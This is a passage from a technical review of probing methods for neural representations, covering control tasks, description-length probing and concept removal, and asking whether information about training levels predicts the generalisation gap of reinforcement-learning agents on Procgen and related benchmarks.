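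Probe accuracy also doesn't always show where in a network the information matters. In one experiment in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe was right every time in all 32 layers of a vision-language model, but intervening had the largest effect in layer 5.

### How much does the probe learn by itself?

Before asking whether a network uses some information, researchers need to know whether a probe's success reflects the representation or the probe's own training. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags, kept that tag wherever the word appeared, and trained probes to predict the tags from the first contextual layer of ELMo. The random tags follow no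 rule, so a probe can only learn them word by word. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task, and they define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

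The large probe was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on real tags, but far better at memorising. Hewitt and Liang therefore recommend selective probes. They also found that two layers can rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6 and 97.2 per cent), but its selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4. They suggest that the first-layer probe relies more on recognising individual words.

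Pimentel and colleagues reject the distinction between a representation that encodes a property and a probe that learns the task. They argue that a probe that predicts the right tags in new text must get the information from the representation, however the probe learned to extract it. They point out that the best solution to the control task is a lookup table from words to tags. Knowing a language involves a lot of memorising, so they see no reason to penalise a probe for memorising well.

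*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a further doubt about control tasks. Its probe got 74.48 per cent of random tags right, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Each random tag depends only on the word, so a representation that identifies the word also determines its tag. This contradicts the assumption behind control tasks that a representation cannot contain information about random tags.

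The position of Pimentel and colleagues has an awkward consequence, which they prove. If BERT never gives the same vector twice, its vectors determine not only each word, as noted earlier, but the whole sentence. For any property T of the words,

I(T; sentence) ≥ I(T; vectors) ≥ I(T; reconstructed sentence) = I(T; sentence)

The first and last terms are equal, so the vectors hold exactly as much information as the sentence. A perfect probe would measure how much a sentence reveals about its grammar and would give the same result for any other encoder that keeps sentences distinct.

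Pimentel and colleagues therefore measure what a representation adds to a simpler one that can be computed from it, such as a fixed vector for each word. For English, BERT added 0.16 bits about parts of speech to fastText's word vectors, or 4.4 per cent of the label's entropy, and 0.55 bits about grammatical relations, or 12.2 per cent. These figures estimate how much the surrounding sentence helps predict the label. They acknowledge that researchers may instead be interested in how easily a probe can extract the information, but leave it to others to define ease of extraction.

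Zhu and Rudzicz tried to reconcile the two approaches. They showed that selectivity measured in cross-entropy instead of accuracy has an error that is a difference between two KL gaps, like the measure of Pimentel and colleagues. They reported that the two criteria agree closely on which probes are good, but the rank correlations between them were only 0.16 in English, 0.14 in Spanish and 0.09 in French, so the criteria can favour quite different probes.

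In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) made the effort of extraction part of the measurement. They ask how long a message must be to transmit all the labels to somebody who already has the representations. One version, the online code, sends the labels in blocks. The sender encodes the first block without a probe, at a cost of ln K per label for K possible labels. Sender and receiver then train identical probes on the labels sent so far and use them to encode the next block:

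description length = t₁ ln K + Σ (labels in block) × (loss on that block of a probe trained on all earlier blocks)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block and the sum runs over the later ones.

For example, suppose there are 10,000 images from 20 videos, and the blocks end at images 100, 1,000 and 10,000. With encoder A, the probe's loss on the next block is 1.0 nat after 100 images and 0.2 after 1,000, so the description length is about 300 + 900 + 1,800 = 3,000 nats. With encoder B, the losses are 2.5 and 1.2, so the length is about 300 + 2,250 + 10,800 = 13,350 nats. After training on all 10,000 images, both probes might have a held-out loss of 0.1, so the final loss would show no difference between the encoders, although the probe needs far more data to identify an image's video from B's representations.

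Voita and Titov repeated the experiment with random tags. On ELMo's input layer, which gives each word the same vector in every context, their probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3 per cent) than on real ones (93.7 per cent). But the description length was 267 kilobits for the random tags and 163 for the real ones, using a second code that also counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights. Of the ten probe designs they tried on this layer, eight were more accurate on the random tags, but all ten gave a shorter description length for the real tags.

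The right measure depends on the claim. Researchers who want to show that an encoder has discarded the background should use the strongest probe they can train, since a weak probe might miss background information that remains. Description length is more suitable for showing that an encoder makes the pole's angle easy to read.

Control tasks have to be adapted for visual control, because the environment label is already arbitrary and randomly renumbering the 20 videos would not make the task any harder or easier. Researchers could instead divide the range of states into 1,000 small cells and give each cell a random label from 1 to 20. To predict these labels in new episodes, a probe would have to identify which cell the state is in and memorize the labels of all 1,000 cells.

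The control should also match the shortcut that researchers suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies a language model's reasoning steps, where a probe might do well just by recognising a step's position in the sequence. One of its controls therefore gives all steps at the same position the same random label. In episodes that always start with an upright pole, a probe could similarly rely on the time since the start.

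### What to compare a loss with

Suppose an encoder has an environment loss of 1.2 nats. Training has made the video harder to read if an untrained encoder with the same architecture has a loss of 0.3, and easier to read if the untrained encoder's loss is 2.9. An untrained encoder is a useful baseline because random layers can preserve a lot of information and, as Alain and Bengio found with handwritten digits, even make it easier to read.

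Voita and Titov compared the trained ELMo with a version that had random weights above the input layer. For parts of speech, the accuracies on the first contextual layer were close, at 97.8 and 95.7 per cent, but the description lengths differed more, at 209 and 273 kilobits. The two codes did not always give the same order. For deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the code that includes the probe's weights was slightly longer for the trained second layer than for the random one (56.8 and 54.3 kilobits), while the online code was shorter for the trained layer (55 and 65 kilobits).

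A second baseline is a probe that receives the raw input (pixels, in visual control). An encoder cannot add information, so if a probe on the representation has a lower loss than the pixel probe, the encoder must have made the information easier to read.

A third baseline is to shuffle the labels and retrain the probe. As in the earlier test with random labels for whole episodes, a held-out loss well below the label's entropy would reveal an error in the experiment. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained probes of increasing size on real and shuffled labels for task progress. The performance gap remained large even for the largest probes.

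In *Decodable but Not Actionable*, Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026) applied all three baselines to eight language models that read technical drawings as text. Linear probes predicted the relation between two elements of a drawing, such as parallel or tangent, with macro-F1 scores of 0.68 to 0.72. Macro-F1 is an average over classes, where 1 is perfect and uniform guessing gives 0.125. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 0.56 to 0.60 lower, and probes on untrained models scored 0.17 to 0.22 lower. A linear classifier given the raw numbers in the drawing scored only 0.37, but a more flexible classifier based on decision trees scored about 0.70. The input therefore already contained the information, and training made it accessible to a linear probe.

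Linear probes also predicted whether a drawing as a whole had too few constraints, too many, or the right number. These scores were higher, at 0.72 to 0.74, but untrained models reached 0.68 to 0.69, so the higher scores are not better evidence of learning.

Liang and colleagues then asked the models themselves to name the relation between two elements. Their answers scored 0.03 to 0.34, compared with 0.68 to 0.73 for probes on the same pairs. Part of this gap arises because the probes had trained on thousands of labelled pairs, while the models had to answer without any examples. Fine-tuning three of the models on 400 labelled pairs improved their answers substantially. A network can apparently hold information it does not use for a task, and learn to use it after a little training.

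### Removing a property and watching the behaviour

To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers have to intervene on that information. Elazar and colleagues (2021) proposed amnesic probing, which removes the information that a probe has found and measures how the network's behaviour changes. According to Tiwari and colleagues, Elazar's team found that a probe's performance on a property need not correlate with the property's importance for the task. Ravichander and colleagues (2021) found that networks encode properties that their task does not require. An encoder may likewise keep the background because nothing in its training removes it.

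With a linear probe, one way to remove information is to project out the probe's direction. If the probe's weights are w, the altered representation is

z′ = z − [(w · z) / (w · w)] w

This projection gives every image the same probe score. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) uses such a projection to check whether robot policies depend on the directions that linear probes find. Other directions may still encode the property, so one can train a new probe on z′, project out its direction, and repeat until linear probes do no better than chance. Nonlinear probes might still detect the property, as they did after the linear erasure methods discussed earlier.

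Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) object that probing classifiers are unreliable tools for removing concepts. One danger is that removal also damages other content. For example, let v be +1 for one video and −1 for another, let θ be the pole's angle, and suppose the two are independent. An encoder outputs

z = (θ + v, θ)

and the policy head reads only the second number, so the video has no effect on the action. A linear probe can identify the video from the first number minus the second, which means that w = (1, −1). Projecting out this direction gives

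z′ = (θ + v/2, θ + v/2)

The second number now depends on the video, so the agent reacts to a tilt that isn't there. A researcher who saw the agent fail would wrongly conclude that it had been using the video. The removal is also incomplete, because the remaining number still carries some information about the video. A second round would reduce the representation to (0, 0) and erase the pole's angle too.

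Projecting out the difference between the average representations for the two videos instead avoids the problem in this example. That difference is (2, 0), so the projection leaves (0, θ), which retains the angle and nothing about the video. But if the pole usually leaned one way in front of one of the videos, the difference would include part of the angle, and this projection would cause damage too.

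Later work has responded to such objections with stricter requirements. Tiwari and colleagues cite Canby and colleagues (2025), who hold that an intervention must remove the targeted property completely and leave unrelated information alone. Tiwari and colleagues checked their own intervention for general damage. Removing the shared features shortened the vector by only 5.7 per cent on average and changed the next-word probabilities by an average KL divergence of 0.11 nats. The model always answered "True" or "False" afterwards. Such checks can detect a network that has stopped working, but they might miss the error in the pole example, where the altered representation looks like an ordinary one for a slightly different angle.

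### Changing the background directly

In visual control, researchers can avoid much of this difficulty because the simulator can draw the same state in front of different backgrounds. They can pass the images through the encoder and policy head and compare the actions. This test uses only representations that the encoder produces, and it does not need a probe to find the right direction. If the action never changes, the agent does not use the background for the states and videos tested, regardless of its environment loss.

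Suppose two agents share the encoder that outputs (θ + v, θ). The first agent's policy head computes the action −θ from the second number. The second agent's head also uses the difference between the two numbers and computes −θ − 0.1v. An environment probe gives the same result for both agents, since they have the same encoder. But switching the video changes only the second agent's action, by 0.2 in every state. The probes that Yang and colleagues applied to CRESP and other encoders likewise could not show how much each agent's actions depended on the background.

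A probe can still help explain a change in the action. Researchers can shift the representation only along the probe's direction, by as much as it differs in that direction between the two images, and measure how much of the change in the action this reproduces. They should compare the result with that of an equally large shift in a random direction. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) makes this comparison for a probe that reads the task's state from an agent's representation, and checks whether the agent's preferred action changes as predicted.

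## Does the measured content predict how well an agent generalises?

An agent trains in a limited number of environments, but its users usually care about how it does in others. The generalisation gap is the difference:

gap = average return in the training environments − average return in new environments

An agent that earns 8 points per episode in its training environments and 3 in new ones has a generalisation gap of 5. If a probe's loss predicted this gap, researchers could estimate how well an agent generalises without testing it in new environments.

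Several experiments have looked for such a relation in video games with randomly generated levels. A level is one fixed layout, often with its own background, and each level counts as an environment. *DRED* (Garcin, Doran and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple maze to explain why recognising the level could harm generalisation. The agent sees only the tiles next to it, and a trail of blue tiles leads to the goal. The agent could learn to follow the trail, which also works in new levels. But it could also learn to recognise each training level from its first view and repeat a memorised route. In one training level this is faster, because there is a shortcut away from the trail. When a new level begins with the same view, the agent takes the memorised route and misses the goal. An agent that memorises routes has to identify the level, so information about the level in its representation may be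 a sign of memorisation.

### A bound on the gap

Garcin and colleagues support this argument with a theorem that they attribute to Bertrán and colleagues (2020):

gap ≤ √(2D² × I / n)

Here n is the number of training levels, which must be drawn at random from the same distribution as the new levels. D is a constant such that the expected return always lies between −D/2 and D/2. Garcin and colleagues define I as the information in the policy's output about which training level the agent is in. The policy head computes this output from the representation Z, so I is at most I(Z; L), where L is now the index of the training level, not a loss. With 200 equally likely levels, I(Z; L) cannot exceed ln 200 = 5.30 nats, so the gap should never exceed 0.23 D.

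But with this definition of I, the theorem is false. Suppose every level opens with a unique picture and gives a reward of 1 for one arbitrary sequence of moves. An agent that has memorised the sequences for all 200 training levels gets a return of 1 in each and almost 0 in new ones, so its gap is about 1. Returns lie between 0 and 1, so D is 2 and the bound is at most 0.46.

The bound can also fail when the information is zero. Suppose the goal is on the left in half of all levels, but happens to be there in 110 of the 200 training levels. An agent that always goes left succeeds in 55 per cent of the training levels and 50 per cent of new ones. Its representation can be the same for every image, and so contain no information, yet its gap is 0.05.

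The error probably comes from confusing two kinds of information. Bertrán and colleagues extended a theorem by Xu and Raginsky (2017), in which I is the information that the learned model as a whole holds about its training set. An agent that has memorised 200 solutions holds far more than 5.30 nats about which levels it trained on. The index of the level behind the current image is a different variable, and whether it predicts the gap is a matter for experiment. (Even a correct theorem of this form would need an upper bound on the information, and a classifier's loss gives a lower one.)

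### Sixteen games with 200 levels each

The first results appeared in *How the Level Sampling Process Impacts Zero-Shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Garcin, Guo and colleagues (2023), and the 2024 paper reports a revised version. Both papers use Procgen, a benchmark of 16 games. In each game, the researchers trained agents on 200 levels for 25 million steps with PPO, a common learning algorithm. PPO has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts the return. The actor and critic shared most of their layers, and a linear probe on the last shared layer predicted the level.

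In 2024, Garcin and colleagues estimated I(Z; L) as ln 200 plus the average log probability that the probe assigned to the correct level, which is the label bound in another notation. They trained and tested the probe on separate recordings of play, which avoids the leak between neighbouring frames.

To vary the information, they changed how often the agent trained on each level:

- Uniform sampling treats all levels alike.
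- Value-loss sampling, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2021, prefers levels where the critic predicts the return badly. The return that follows a given view differs between levels, so a critic can predict it perfectly only if the representation identifies the level. A low value loss may therefore mean that the agent has begun to memorise a level, and the method then avoids that level.
- Probe-based sampling prefers levels that the probe identifies poorly.

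They also tried two mixtures. The table gives averages over all games, with five runs per game. The scores are percentages of the average test score with uniform sampling.

| Sampling | Information (nats) | Probe accuracy (%) | Training score | Test score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 3.31 | 49 | 153 | 100 | 53 |
| Value loss and uniform | 2.84 | 39 | 171 | 125 | 46 |
| Value loss | 2.61 | 35 | 170 | 130 | 40 |
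| Value loss and probe | 2.60 | 34 | 171 | 131 | 40 |
| Probe | 2.00 | 19 | 113 | 97 | 16 |

The methods with more information about the level also had larger gaps. All the accuracies are far above the 0.5 per cent expected from guessing. In the 2023 version, Garcin and colleagues found similar accuracies of 49 per cent for uniform sampling, 34 for value-loss sampling and 23 for probe-based sampling.

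In the 2024 version, the correlation between information and the generalisation gap across games and methods was 0.60, and the rank correlation was 0.50. The rank correlation in the earlier version was 0.53. The p-value for the 2024 rank correlation, below 10⁻⁵⁰, overstates the certainty because a value that small requires counting all 400 runs as independent, although they come from only 16 games.

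An agent can have a small gap between its training and test scores and still perform poorly in new levels. Probe-based sampling had the smallest gap but also the lowest test score, because its agents did much worse in training. In the game Dodgeball, it lowered the training score from 4.6 to 1.0 and the test score from 1.6 to 0.9, compared with uniform sampling. This nearly closed the gap, and the measured information fell from 2.51 to 0.89 nats. An agent that has hardly learned to play has a low score that cannot fall much further in a new level, and it may also have had little reason to learn to tell the levels apart. How much an agent has learned could therefore explain both the gap and the information.

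Network size and training length cannot explain these differences, since they were the same for every method. The difference between value-loss and uniform sampling is also harder to explain by how much the agents learned, because agents with value-loss sampling had higher training scores but less measured information and a smaller generalisation gap.

### The same comparison game by game

The relation is weaker within individual games. When Garcin and colleagues replaced uniform with value-loss sampling, the information fell in 11 games, and the gap shrank in ten of those. The information rose in the other five games, but the gap grew in only one, by 0.2 points. The information and the gap therefore moved in the same direction in 11 of the 16 games, whereas predicting a smaller gap for every game would have been right in 14.

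The size of the changes fits the theory better. The gap changed by at most 0.4 points in the five games where the information rose, but shrank by more than a point in five of the 11 games where the information fell.

Differences in the generalisation gap between games are also hard to predict from the measured information. With uniform sampling alone, the published averages for the 16 games give a correlation of about 0.40 between information and gap. Two unrelated quantities would show a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about one time in eight. In Bossfight, the representation held at least 4.19 nats about the level, but the agent's score fell only from 8.0 in training to 7.4 on new levels. In Dodgeball, it held at least 2.51 nats, and the score fell by about two thirds.

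One possible reason, suggested by Maze and Bigfish, is that the level label is most useful when it stands for information the agent could do without. In Maze, the agent sees the whole layout, which identifies the level but is also needed to find the way. An agent that could solve any maze and one that had memorised 200 routes might both hold the full 5.30 nats of information about the level. Value-loss sampling did not reduce this information, and the generalisation gap stayed near 4 points. In Bigfish, many levels look alike, but some have a distinctive background, from which an agent can infer when and where fish will appear. Value-loss sampling cut the information from 4.33 to 1.74 nats and the gap from 6.3 to 2.1 points, and the test score rose from 4.2 to 11.5.

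Results from another game, Heist, suggest that the problem with the theorem also occurs outside invented examples. The generalisation gap with uniform sampling was 5.1 points. If Heist scores lie between 0 and 10, the bound allows a gap of at most 4.6 points, even for a representation that identifies every level.

### Separate representations for the actor and the critic

In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) compared agents whose actor and critic share a representation with agents whose actor and critic have separate ones. They estimated information with a nearest-neighbour method that Kraskov and colleagues (2004) introduced and Ross (2014) extended to pairs of a discrete and a continuous variable. For each representation, the method finds the distance to the third-nearest neighbour from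 the same level, then counts the representations from any level within that distance. If nearly all belong to the same level, the estimated information about the level is high.

This method needs no probe, but its result is neither a lower nor an upper bound. It also uses no held-out data. Garcin and colleagues used 4,096 time steps per measurement, about 20 per level, so some of the nearest neighbours may come from the same episode. That would raise the estimate even if the representation held only the state.

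The table shows how four kinds of information changed in PPO when the actor and critic had separate representations. The percentages are relative to the shared representation.

| Information about | Measure | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training level | I(Z; L) | −20% | +35% |
| The return that followed | I(Z; V) | +37% | +41% |
| The action between two successive steps (inverse dynamics) | I((Z, Z′); A) | +23% | −48% |
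| The next representation (forward dynamics) | I(Z; Z′) | −96% | +324% |

The critic held more information about the level, as its task would suggest. Garcin and colleagues give the example of an agent that accepts or rejects parts on an assembly line. The actor only needs to represent whether the current part is defective, but the critic also needs to represent how many parts are left, which depends on the level.

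Even an ideal actor's representation can hold some information about the level. Suppose 10 per cent of parts are defective in one level and 30 per cent in another, and the two levels are equally common. A representation that encodes only whether the part is defective holds 0.03 nats of information about the level, even though the agent has memorised nothing.

Separating the actor's and critic's representations improved PPO's scores on both training and new levels, while the actor's representation held less information about the level. The separate version also outperformed a shared network with four times as many parameters, so a larger network does not explain the improvement.

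Comparing algorithms gives the opposite result. PPG, a variant of PPO, also periodically trains the actor's representation to predict the return. With separate networks, PPG's actor kept an estimated 75.5 per cent of the images' information about the level and PPO's kept 52.3 per cent, yet PPG performed better. Most of the increase came from PPG's extra training updates, and performance improved only when these updates used large, varied batches. Longer training can therefore raise I(Z; L) without making the agent worse.

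Garcin and colleagues also changed the information by adding training tasks for the actor, and observed the effect on performance. The table lists four of these changes.

| Change to the actor's training | Share of level information kept, before and after | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|
| PPO: match distances to differences in value (MICo) | 52.3% → 84.7% | Generally worse |
| PPG: predict the dynamics | 75.5% → 71.2% | Usually better |
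| PPO: randomly alter the images | 52.3% → 54.3% | Better |
| PPG: predict each action's advantage over the average | 75.5% → 63.3% | Not noticeable |

The results for MICo and dynamics prediction fit the theory, but altering the images helped without reducing the information about the level, and predicting the advantage reduced that information without helping. None of the added tasks changed only the information about the level. MICo also lowered the share of information about the action from 99.9 to 87.5 per cent, which alone might explain its worse performance.

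The researchers suggest that what matters is how much of the information applies to all levels. For any quantity Y, such as the return, they split the information into two parts:

I(Z; Y) = I(Z; Y | L) + [I(Z; L) − I(Z; L | Y)]

The first term is the information the representation contains about Y within a given level, and the bracketed term is the part specific to the level. On this view, PPG's large batches help because they make it harder to predict the return by recognising levels.

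### Information about the state, and distance between representations

Hjelm, Mazoure and colleagues (2022), in *The Sandbox Environment for Generalizable Agent Research (SEGAR)*, tested whether the information about the state in an agent's representation predicts generalisation. SEGAR simulates objects that move and collide, and it records factors such as their position, mass and charge. The researchers trained PPO agents on different numbers of tasks, froze the encoders, and then trained a small network to distinguish true pairs of representations and factors from mismatched ones. Such a network also gives a lower bound on mutual information, but they reported its accuracy because accuracy always lies between 0 and 1.

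They found no relationship between this accuracy and the agents' performance. Some trends appeared when they added self-supervised training tasks, but none was statistically significant, and they note that their estimator has high variance.

Accuracy is also a coarse measure of information. If half of the pairs are mismatched, a representation that narrows an angle to a tenth of its range holds 2.30 nats and allows 95 per cent accuracy. Narrowing the angle to a hundredth doubles the information but raises the accuracy only to 99.5 per cent. The lack of correlation is therefore weak evidence that the information doesn't matter, and it applies only to information about the state, not about the identity of the training level.

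A measure that ignored the representation predicted generalisation better. Hjelm and colleagues calculated the distance between the factors of the training tasks and those of the test tasks, and found that larger distances were associated with larger generalisation gaps (p = 0.000015). When they analysed different kinds of task separately, the trend was clear only in arenas without obstacles, and not in the easiest of those.

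Lyu, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, propose a predictor that uses the representation but not its information. They consider an agent that trains on clean images and then meets a distractor, such as a new background. If the physics and starting states stay the same, their bound is

gap ≤ c₁ × c₂ × ϱ × (1 − γᵀ⁺¹) / (1 − γ)

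where ϱ is the largest distance between the representations of an image with and without the distractor. The constant c₂ limits how much the action can change per unit of that distance, and c₁ limits how much the reward can change per unit of action. The last factor adds up the discounted effect over an episode of T + 1 steps. With c₁ = c₂ = 1, ϱ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and a long episode, the bound is about 1.

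The derivation compares rewards at the same states with and without the distractor, so it leaves out the harm when a wrong action leads to a worse state, such as one in which a pole has started to fall. Lyu and colleagues report that their experiments on a benchmark with changed colours and backgrounds agree with the theory.

Distance and information can differ greatly. If an encoder stores the video's index in very small numbers, its representations identify the video, but the distance between the representations of two videos is almost zero. If the policy head gives those numbers large weights, c₂ is large. Distance combined with c₂ therefore reflects the effect on the action more closely than information does. But measuring the distance requires images with the new backgrounds, whereas researchers can measure I(Z; L) with only the training levels.

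### Training levels and unseen environments

The level probes on Procgen predicted which training level an agent was in. Yang and colleagues' environment probes predicted which of 20 background videos was playing. The agents had seen none of these videos in training, so they could not have memorised a route or a return for any of them. If a probe can identify unseen videos, new backgrounds still affect the representation, which may disturb the policy even without memorisation.

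The two measurements can therefore differ for the same encoder. Suppose an encoder has learned to ignore the two videos it trained with but still encodes other backgrounds. A probe for the training label would measure no information, while a probe for the 20 new videos could measure nearly 3 nats. The measurement on the new videos would be the better warning that the agent may generalise poorly.

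With only two training videos, I(Z; L) also cannot exceed ln 2 = 0.693 nats, so it can vary very little. Even if the bound were valid for this quantity, at 0.693 nats it would only limit the gap to 0.83 D, and the gap can never exceed D anyway.

CRESP's high environment loss and good returns on unseen videos fit the idea that ignoring new backgrounds helps an agent generalise. But CRESP also has a low state loss, so the better returns may come from representing the body more accurately.
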